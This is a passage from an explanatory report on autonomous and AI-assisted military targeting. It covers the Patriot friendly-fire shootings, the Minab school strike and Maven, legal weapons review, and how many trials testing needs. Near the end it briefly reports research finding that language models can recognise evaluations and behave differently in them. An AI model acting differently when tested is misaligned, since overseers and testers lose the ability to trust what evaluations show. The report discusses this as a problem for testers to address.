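To get the figures in the last column, the army needs information that none of the five stages has used, such as a fresh picture from another drone or a list of clinics from an aid organisation. A program from a separate firm is not an independent check if it loads the same map. A final check will also block some strikes that break no rule, so a commander has to decide how many escaped launchers to accept in return for having the check.

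### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, apparently mistaking it for an enemy one. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated the system's performance and judged the defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success, since the batteries engaged all nine that threatened their areas and none of the missiles did any damage. It also warned that the data were often insufficient to show exactly why the shootings happened.

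On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery's equipment sent an identification signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

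The British inquiry found that most of the people involved had followed their instructions (summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004).

| Part | What people had done | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Ground crew tested its encrypted mode before the engines started | It had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit did not show |
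| Aircrew | They checked the switches and flew at the published speed and height | They did not know that the transponder was silent |
| Patriot computer | Programmers gave it criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles | The criteria covered missiles from all over the world, so they were very broad |
| Patriot crew | They followed the rules of engagement | They lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted mode of identification |
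| Communications | The battery relayed messages by radio through a neighbour | Its own equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture |
| Airspace plan | Planners published a procedure for returning aircraft | They had not considered where the batteries were |

The army had a procedure for aircraft with broken transponders, but the aircrew could use it only if they knew about the fault. A working transponder would have prevented the attack. The inquiry also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, if the crew had waited to fire.

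US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the battery's crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry accepted that the transponder mattered but listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. The British list seems more useful to a designer, because transponders will sometimes fail.

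The second shooting, on 2 April, shows how a shared mistake can look like confirmation. A battery in central Iraq mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the air-defence command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's summary, which says the operators were "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The centre ordered the batteries to fire two missiles, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. The summary does not explain how anyone confused an aircraft with a much faster missile. The two batteries used the same kind of system, so their agreement was probably much weaker evidence than the operators thought.

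### Trusting the system without question

Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war hit friendly aircraft. The general in charge of the army's air-defence school asked researchers at the Army Research Laboratory why this had happened, and was especially worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". The researchers, who were psychologists and engineers, read documents from the inquiries, interviewed staff and watched crews train.

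*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that tests had repeatedly shown that the Patriot's software could misclassify what its radar detected. Developers did not fully correct this, and the crews' trainers never learned of it. Training consisted largely of routine drills, and the organisation encouraged "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". As engineers automated more functions over 25 years, nobody worked out whether operators could do the tasks left to them.

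Automation bias is therefore partly a product of the organisation, and Hawley warns against blaming the crews too much. But the evidence is retrospective. The researchers did not test experimentally how often a crew would accept a wrong label, or whether a more sceptical crew would have held fire when a missile appeared to be a minute away.

The Defense Science Board gave another reason why rare errors mattered so much. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, over 4,000 for every ballistic missile that the batteries engaged. With some 60 batteries, there may have been millions of occasions when a battery could observe a friendly aircraft. Even a very low error rate could therefore produce several mistakes, as with the classifier in the town with twenty fighters. Designers had built the largely automatic mode for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq almost everything in the air was friendly.

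The Board also found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had ever fixed it properly. Similar accidents have happened since. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another aircraft, according to the Navy investigation described in Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic.

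### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike killed civilians at the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to Egypt Independent.

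Public sources showed that the building was a school. It stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Air Force Times cites satellite pictures showing that a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, and reports that the school had its own website. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that separate entrances were added at about the same time, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

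In March an unnamed American official told reporters that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that at least one American missile had struck the school and that the administration had not directly accepted blame. Investigators had sent their findings to Central Command in April. Members of Congress demanded the release of the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Pentagon had still not published them by 26 November.

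Much of the argument concerns the Maven Smart System, which is built on software from the data company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as a decision-support program that officials used to identify important targets and help choose weapons. With its help, American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

Officials and other unnamed sources have given the press several accounts of what went wrong:

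- An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes this from the Los Angeles Times.
- The targeting platform displayed alerts to verify old intelligence again, and people ignored them for "expediency". Three sources told CNN this, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.
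- People were to blame, and AI was not. This was the account that sources gave for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* in March.
- Outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm, and reliance on Maven all contributed. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) attributes this to the Pentagon's unreleased review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, traces it to a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in the review.

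These accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. That alone could explain the strike, because a slower staff using the same database might have attacked the same building. If the report about the 2019 note is right, the military had the relevant fact but failed to pass it from one system to another, much as the patrol system might lose a report of a clinic.

Maven's role is much less clear. "Reliance on Maven" could mean that the program proposed the school as a target, that planners took the school from an old list and used Maven to process it quickly, or that they skipped a check because they trusted the program. Each would call for a different remedy. The public evidence does not establish which happened, or that automation bias affected anyone who approved the strike. Investigators would need to know where the target came from, who saw the alerts and how long each person had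 to review the target. The Decoder reports that it is also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional step in which staff check the accuracy of the underlying intelligence.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" and works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) reports that Amodei, the CEO, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

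Amodei's answer is plausible for a supplier whose model runs inside another company's product on classified networks. If people approved every target, Anthropic's prohibition on lethal autonomous warfare would probably not have applied, even if Claude helped select the school.

### Labels that travel with the data

Programmers use the term interface contract for an agreement on what one program must send to another and what the receiver may assume about it. The army could require every sighting in the patrol system to carry a record like this invented one:

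```
object:           vehicle, possible missile launcher
score:            0.62, validated in daylight only
observed:         18:42:10, drone 3, camera
protected sites:  unconfirmed clinic, 300 m away
permitted use:    propose to operator; no strike without approval
expires:          18:43:10
```

The contract would also need rules for handling the record:

- A program rejects any message with a missing field.
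- Copying a record never changes the time of observation.
- No program may raise a score without new evidence, and it must name the evidence.
- Any program may add a restriction, but only the authority that set a restriction may remove it.

The third rule addresses the mistake with the F/A-18. If both batteries' reports had named the software that classified the aircraft, the command centre could have counted them as one piece of evidence instead of two. The last rule would carry the classifier firm's terms to the army even if the contracts in between left them out, although the army could still program its own software to ignore those terms.

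An interface can transmit a label accurately even when the label is wrong. Faithfully transmitting "naval facility" would not have saved the school in Minab. Transmitting the date of the last observation might have, but only if someone had acted on it, and people reportedly ignored alerts of this kind. An expired record should therefore block a strike until a named person verifies it again. Commanders will sometimes want to override the block, and they should have to give a reason when they do.

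Scores are also hard to combine. One firm's 0.62 may mean that 62 per cent of such sightings are correct, while another's may only show how a sighting ranks against others. Older systems may be unable to store the labels. The Decoder reports that the military's target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and that its replacement is years late.

An outside source can catch some errors that are passed on with labels. Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person. For a school with a website and a visible playground, this could have provided the independent check in the last column of the table. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly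 Iran School Strike*. Whether that helps depends on the data the new software uses, because checking targets against the old database may only confirm the old mistake faster.

### One party responsible for the whole

In 2003 a land commander held operational command of the American army's Patriot batteries, while an air operations centre in another country coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of air defence. Although liaison officers connected the two, the aircraft's return route was planned without accounting for the batteries, and at least one battery lacked codes that all the coalition's aircraft used.

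An army can reduce such gaps by making one office responsible for each limit from the first sensor to the explosion. For the patrol system's hospital rule, the office would need the power to see every supplier's test results, reject a component, and ground the system when a map is too old. Two of the British recommendations after the Tornado's loss have the same purpose. One was to have a control authority check every aircraft's transponder after take-off by sending a signal and waiting for the answer. This tests the whole connection, whereas the ground crew had tested only one end of it. The other was to make the cockpit warning work for every kind of transponder failure.

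Appointing such an office can also narrow the responsibility gap between engineers and commanders, provided its staff understand the parts. That is difficult when suppliers keep their software secret, and harder still in a network whose sensors and weapons change from hour to hour, or in a coalition, where no single government can give orders to everyone. In those cases the office might approve a fixed list of combinations and forbid the rest, though this would reduce the flexibility that armies want from a network.

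### Giving people a task they can do

After the Patriot shootings, the Defense Science Board called for more operator control, supported by new displays, software and training. Hawley quotes its advice that crews practise on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". But people may be too slow during a heavy missile attack, so the Patriot still needs an automatic mode for such attacks. A commander should be able to restrict this mode when most aircraft nearby are friendly.

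Van Diggelen and colleagues, at TNO, offer reusable ways of dividing work between people and machines, which they call team design patterns. In one, people make the morally important decisions before the mission and the machine carries them out. In another, people also decide again at the last moment, when they know more. In a third, the machine only detects morally sensitive situations and passes them to a person. The researchers warn against giving someone a decision without enough time or information, because that person will take the blame for a fault in the design.

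In a trial of a human-machine team, eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town where unarmed, dog-shaped robots helped them search for victims of an explosion. The soldiers wanted meaningful control, but some did not want to have to approve many of the robots' actions to get it. The soldiers also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. The trial was small and involved no weapons, so it is better evidence of what soldiers find burdensome than of what prevents wrongful attacks.

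Combining these patterns looks sensible for the patrol system. The commander's advance limits would filter out some proposals before they reached the operator. For the rest, the display would first show the reasons against the strike, such as the low score or the unconfirmed clinic, next to a live picture that the language model has not summarised. The operator could then spend her minute on a question she has some chance of answering. If proposals arrive faster than she can examine them, the software should hold them back instead of giving her less time for each.

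Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on civilian harm and briefed the Patriot inquiry, told O'Connor that militaries rarely get AI tools with features to prevent such harm because they rarely ask for them. He is less concerned about whether a person or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the result afterwards. An army that does not find out whom its strikes killed cannot tell how many violations its final check catches, if any.

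## Testing and legal review before and after deployment

An army needs a way to judge whether this work has succeeded, preferably before anyone is hurt. Lawyers assess whether a weapon can be used lawfully, and testers measure what it does. Lawyers need the testers' figures to judge the patrol system, and testers cannot count violations until someone has defined what counts as one.

### What Article 36 asks

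Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, from which the campaign group took its name, applies to any state in the treaty that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers usually ask:

- Does a treaty ban this type of weapon, as one bans most cluster munitions?
- Would it cause suffering that serves no military purpose?
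- Can its users direct it at a particular military objective and limit its effects?
- Would it do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment?

The ICRC wants legal reviewers to consider the Martens clause as well. Reviewers can approve a weapon with conditions, for instance that forces use it only at sea.

Each state reviews its own weapons. In the United States, military lawyers review a weapon for the service that wants it. Sweden uses a committee that includes medical and technical experts. No outside body checks the results, and states do not have to publish them. More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires these reviews, but researchers have found regular review procedures in only about twenty. Others may conduct reviews without disclosing them. The United States never joined the protocol, but has reviewed its weapons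 since the 1970s under its own policy.

### Why software fits the review poorly

Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, because a soldier can misuse almost anything. A rifle passes review even though a soldier could use it to shoot a prisoner. The reviewer only has to establish that a soldier can aim the rifle, and leaves the choice of target to the soldier.

The patrol system's munition may make part of that choice itself. The reviewer then has to assess how well it tells launchers from cranes, which depends on the light, the landscape and what else is on the road. A munition may be lawful in an empty desert at noon but not beside a village at dusk, and both settings could be part of its normal use.

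Unlike a rifle, which will work the same way next year, a system that relies on a classifier and a hospital map can change after its review. The firm may retrain the classifier in March, and staff may change the map every day, so a review completed in January gives limited assurance by summer.

Reviewers must also decide what counts as the weapon. A ministry could buy a system's language model as office software and never send it to a weapons lawyer. A review that left out the model would miss failures at the interfaces, which appear only when the parts work together. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That software would then get a legal review, but lawyers might also have to examine many programs that never contribute to a strike.

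### Reviewing in stages

Damian Copeland and Lauren Sanders, legal scholars in Australia, argue for spreading the legal review over the weapon's whole life, starting during design. Where software performs a task that the law normally leaves to a person, they also want the reviewer to consider the rules on targeting. Early review lets a lawyer ask for changes to the design, such as a better camera, instead of waiting to approve, restrict or reject a finished weapon after the army has spent the money.

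For the patrol system, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | The lawyer's question | What the answer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | May the munition attack a launcher that nobody has approved individually? | The setting for a lost link |
| Design | Can its sensors detect people near the launcher? | The choice of camera |
| Testing | How often does it break a rule, and in what conditions? | The permitted times and places |
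| Purchase | Do the results support the way the army plans to use it? | Whether the army buys it |
| Service | Have the software, the enemy or the surroundings changed? | Whether the approval still holds |

A lawyer who has advised a project for five years may find it hard to reject the result. The army can reduce this problem by giving the final decision to a lawyer who took no part in the design. States with few weapons lawyers will struggle to staff five stages. They could share test results with allies, though each state would still have to apply its own reading of the law.

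### The American directive

The United States has put a form of staged review into policy through the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09 and first issued in 2012. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it imposed no major new limits.

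Designers must allow for human judgement and use technologies and data that the relevant staff can audit and explain. The controls must show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the intended time, area and other limits, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.

Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Lawyers complete a preliminary review before the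 first approval and a full review before the second.

Some weapons do not need the senior officials' approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups that an operator has selected
- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects
- supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels in the same way
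- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (jamming, for example) against objects

These weapons still need testing and legal review. The directive does not cover mines, cyber operations, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so the patrol system's language model might fall outside it. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver.

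Whether the patrol system needs senior review depends largely on how it is set to act when it loses its link. If the munition always waits for the operator to pick a particular launcher, it is semi-autonomous and does not need the review. If the army also intends it to have a mode that attacks launchers by itself, it needs both approvals. Having the operator select "launchers" in general would not avoid this requirement, because a type of vehicle does not count as a specific group under the directive.

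Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Its example is the Altius drone, made by the American arms company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack. An army could turn such a drone into an autonomous weapon by changing the instructions it gives operators, without altering any code. American commanders would need specific approval from officials to do so. Tests with an operator in charge would give those officials little evidence of how the drone behaves without one.

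### Whose intentions the directive measures

The directive repeatedly requires weapons to perform in a way "consistent with commander and operator intentions". It defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The definition also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

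This wording works for a munition that strays outside its area, but less well when the commander's intention is itself criminal. The directive covers that case separately by requiring everyone who authorises or operates a weapon to obey the law. In effect, it has the machine tested mainly against intentions and relies on people to apply the law.

To find out whether the patrol system also responds to the law, testers would have to give it orders that it should reject. The directive does not expressly call for such tests. It also does not mention suppliers' intentions, so nobody would test whether the munition complies with the AI company's terms unless the contract required it.

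The directive also says that developers must minimise failures by reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but it gives no number. They do not have to avoid all risk by making a system that never attacks.

### The 2026 revision and the Pentagon's testers

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's order of 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and requires a review every year. IANS reported that the new version had still not appeared in late September. The order also calls for standard methods of testing national-security AI within 120 days, and for a test range if Congress provides the money. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

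Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth in a letter a week later how the Pentagon would manage the risks if a new version of the directive shortened testing. A Pentagon official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The 2023 text does not require a human in the loop, because it lets senior officials approve weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the earlier revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried than Gallego because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should write into law the human role in decisions to use force.

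A Senate committee's defence bill would similarly make the directive's review process law, require weapons to record how they selected targets, and create a database of failures and near misses. The bill's prospects were uncertain in the summer, and the House version gave the Pentagon more discretion.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent testing office, to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The Pentagon's next budget request proposed cutting the office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The office sets standards, approves the plans for major programmes and assesses the results, but the armed services conduct most tests themselves, so the cuts threaten independent oversight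 more than the testing itself.

Demand for testing is likely to grow. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants the new command to begin work by 1 October 2027. The command's mission includes building unmanned systems rapidly and in large numbers.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the army wants the munition to break the 500 m rule in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the cases where the rule matters. Testers run n trials and see no violations. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean record is

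(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails at a true rate p, the chance that it completes n independent tests without a failure is about e^(−np). Statisticians usually look for the rate at which this chance is only 5 per cent. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After n tests without a failure, testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

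| To show a rate below | Clean trials needed | Trials needed if one violation occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

At 100 trials a day, an army would need 300 days to fly 30,000. A munition that breaks the rule once in 20,000 cases, half the rate the army allows, would still have only about a 22 per cent chance of completing those trials without a violation.

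The calculation also assumes that each trial tests the rule. If a launcher comes near a hospital on only one flight in 50, 30,000 ordinary flights contain 600 useful trials, enough to show a rate below 1 in 200. Testers therefore have to arrange difficult encounters instead of waiting for them.

Repeated trials at the same place may add little. If testers fly 1,000 trials at each of 30 sites, they have plenty of evidence about random errors. But if the munition fails wherever roofs are made of a certain metal, they have examined only 30 cases, and it could still fail at up to 10 per cent of places.

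War makes these problems worse because the enemy looks for the weapon's mistakes. A decoy that fools the seeker once in 10,000 random encounters will fool it far more often after the enemy learns why it works. Testers need a separate team that tries to deceive the munition, and should report both the failure rate and how long the team took to succeed.

### What simulation adds

In simulation, testers can run 30,000 approaches overnight and put buses, patients and children beside the launcher without endangering anyone. They can also change one fact or order at a time, which makes it practical to repeat the tracking tests thousands of times.

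A simulator contains only what its programmers put into it. If its dusk is brighter than real dusk, a munition that passes every simulated test may still fail at real dusk. Testers need real flights to establish how far to trust the simulated results.

For example, testers might repeat 300 of the simulated approaches with a real munition. If the real munition never breaks a rule that the simulated one kept, they can conclude that such mismatches happen in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Another million simulated runs would not reduce that bound. To lower it to 1 in 10,000, they would need more real flights or a good argument about which cases are dangerous.

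Simulation can help with that argument. If it identifies the hardest 1 per cent of situations, and testers then fly 300 trials in those without a failure, failures in the hard cases are limited to 1 per cent of 1 per cent, or 1 in 10,000 of all cases. The testers would still need evidence about the easier 99 per cent, and the simulation may be wrong about which cases are hard.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that some current language models can recognise a test, so their good behaviour in one may not carry over to a mission. This matters more for the patrol system's language model than for its classifier. Testers can make a test harder to recognise by replaying records of real missions, but they cannot be certain that the model has not noticed.

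### Measuring ethical performance

Counting violations works for the 500 m rule because everyone can agree whether the munition broke it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, has tried to extend measurement to ethics through its Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) programme. The programme aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. It does not build weapons.

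In December 2024 DARPA announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, RTX and the University of New South Wales. CoVar, a small American firm, planned to represent scenarios and the commander's intent as networks of linked facts, and to use those networks to calculate how challenging each scenario was. The announcement gave no results, so it does not show that anyone can measure ethical performance.

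A good measure of how difficult test scenarios are would still be useful. A manufacturer could otherwise report 10,000 correct decisions without mentioning that 9,900 of them involved a lone launcher in a desert. The measure would also let an army compare two weapons that different firms had tested on different scenarios.

Someone has to decide what makes a situation difficult and which answer is right. ASIMOV is guided by the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, so a high score would show conformity with one military's values. A different panel of experts might produce a different scale, as with the expert checklist for proportionality that Li and colleagues used. Scores would be easier to trust if the programme also published the cases on which its experts disagreed.

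### When an update needs a new review

The evidence from 30,000 trials applies mostly to the version tested. If the classifier firm releases an update every month and the army flies 100 trials a day, testers can complete only about 3,000 trials before the next version arrives. They then cannot show an error rate below about 1 in 1,000 from trials of a single version.

The American directive requires appropriate testing of any change made after the first operational tests. If a change creates a new operating state, testers must examine how the weapon behaves in it. The weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. The directive does not define "substantially".

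It also requires developers to show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. When a fault appears during a war, the need to correct it quickly conflicts with the need to retest. Taking the weapon out of use until the correction has passed its tests is safest, but a commander under missile attack may not accept that.

The army could settle the triggers for the patrol system in advance:

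| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| A clinic is added to the map | Automatic check that every component has received it |
| The hospital distance rises from 500 m to 1 km | Rerun the tests on distance |
| The distance falls | The same tests, plus approval by the commander and a lawyer |
| The classifier is retrained, or a new camera is fitted | Full simulation, new flights in the hardest conditions, and a lawyer's review of the results |
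| The language model is replaced | Replay old reports and compare what the two versions omit |
| The army moves the system from desert to farmland | New flights and a new legal review, even if the software is the same |
| The enemy starts using decoys | New tests against the decoys |
| The munition may now continue after a lost link | New legal review and senior approval |

The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. The last entry might alter one line in a settings file, while a new version of the map display could alter thousands of lines without affecting a strike.

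Engineers can reduce the burden of retesting by keeping the distance check in a small, separate program that classifier updates do not change. Earlier tests of that program then remain useful. But a retrained classifier may give the program different positions or labels, so testers still have to retest the whole system, though less often.

None of this works if a supplier can change its product unannounced, which the president's memorandum tells agencies to prevent.

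### Who pays, and who finds out

The army pays for ranges, aircraft and lawyers, and the supplier pays for engineers and may have to disclose weaknesses. Delay may also leave soldiers and cities exposed to launchers that a better munition would have destroyed. If the army skips the tests, any undiscovered fault will mainly harm people near the target, who had no part in the decision.

Contract terms affect how often a system is tested. A supplier that must pay for every retest has a reason to describe its updates as minor, but if it pays for none, it has little reason to limit the number of updates. The supplier could pay for automated tests of each version, and the army for test flights and legal review. Whoever pays, the army should decide which tests an update needs.

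Missions flown after deployment can add to the evidence, but only if someone looks for violations. If investigators find only one violation in ten, 30,000 missions without a recorded violation show a rate below 1 in 1,000, rather than the 1 in 10,000 they would show if every violation were found. To get the stronger result, an army must either fly ten times as many missions or send people to investigate what happened on the ground.
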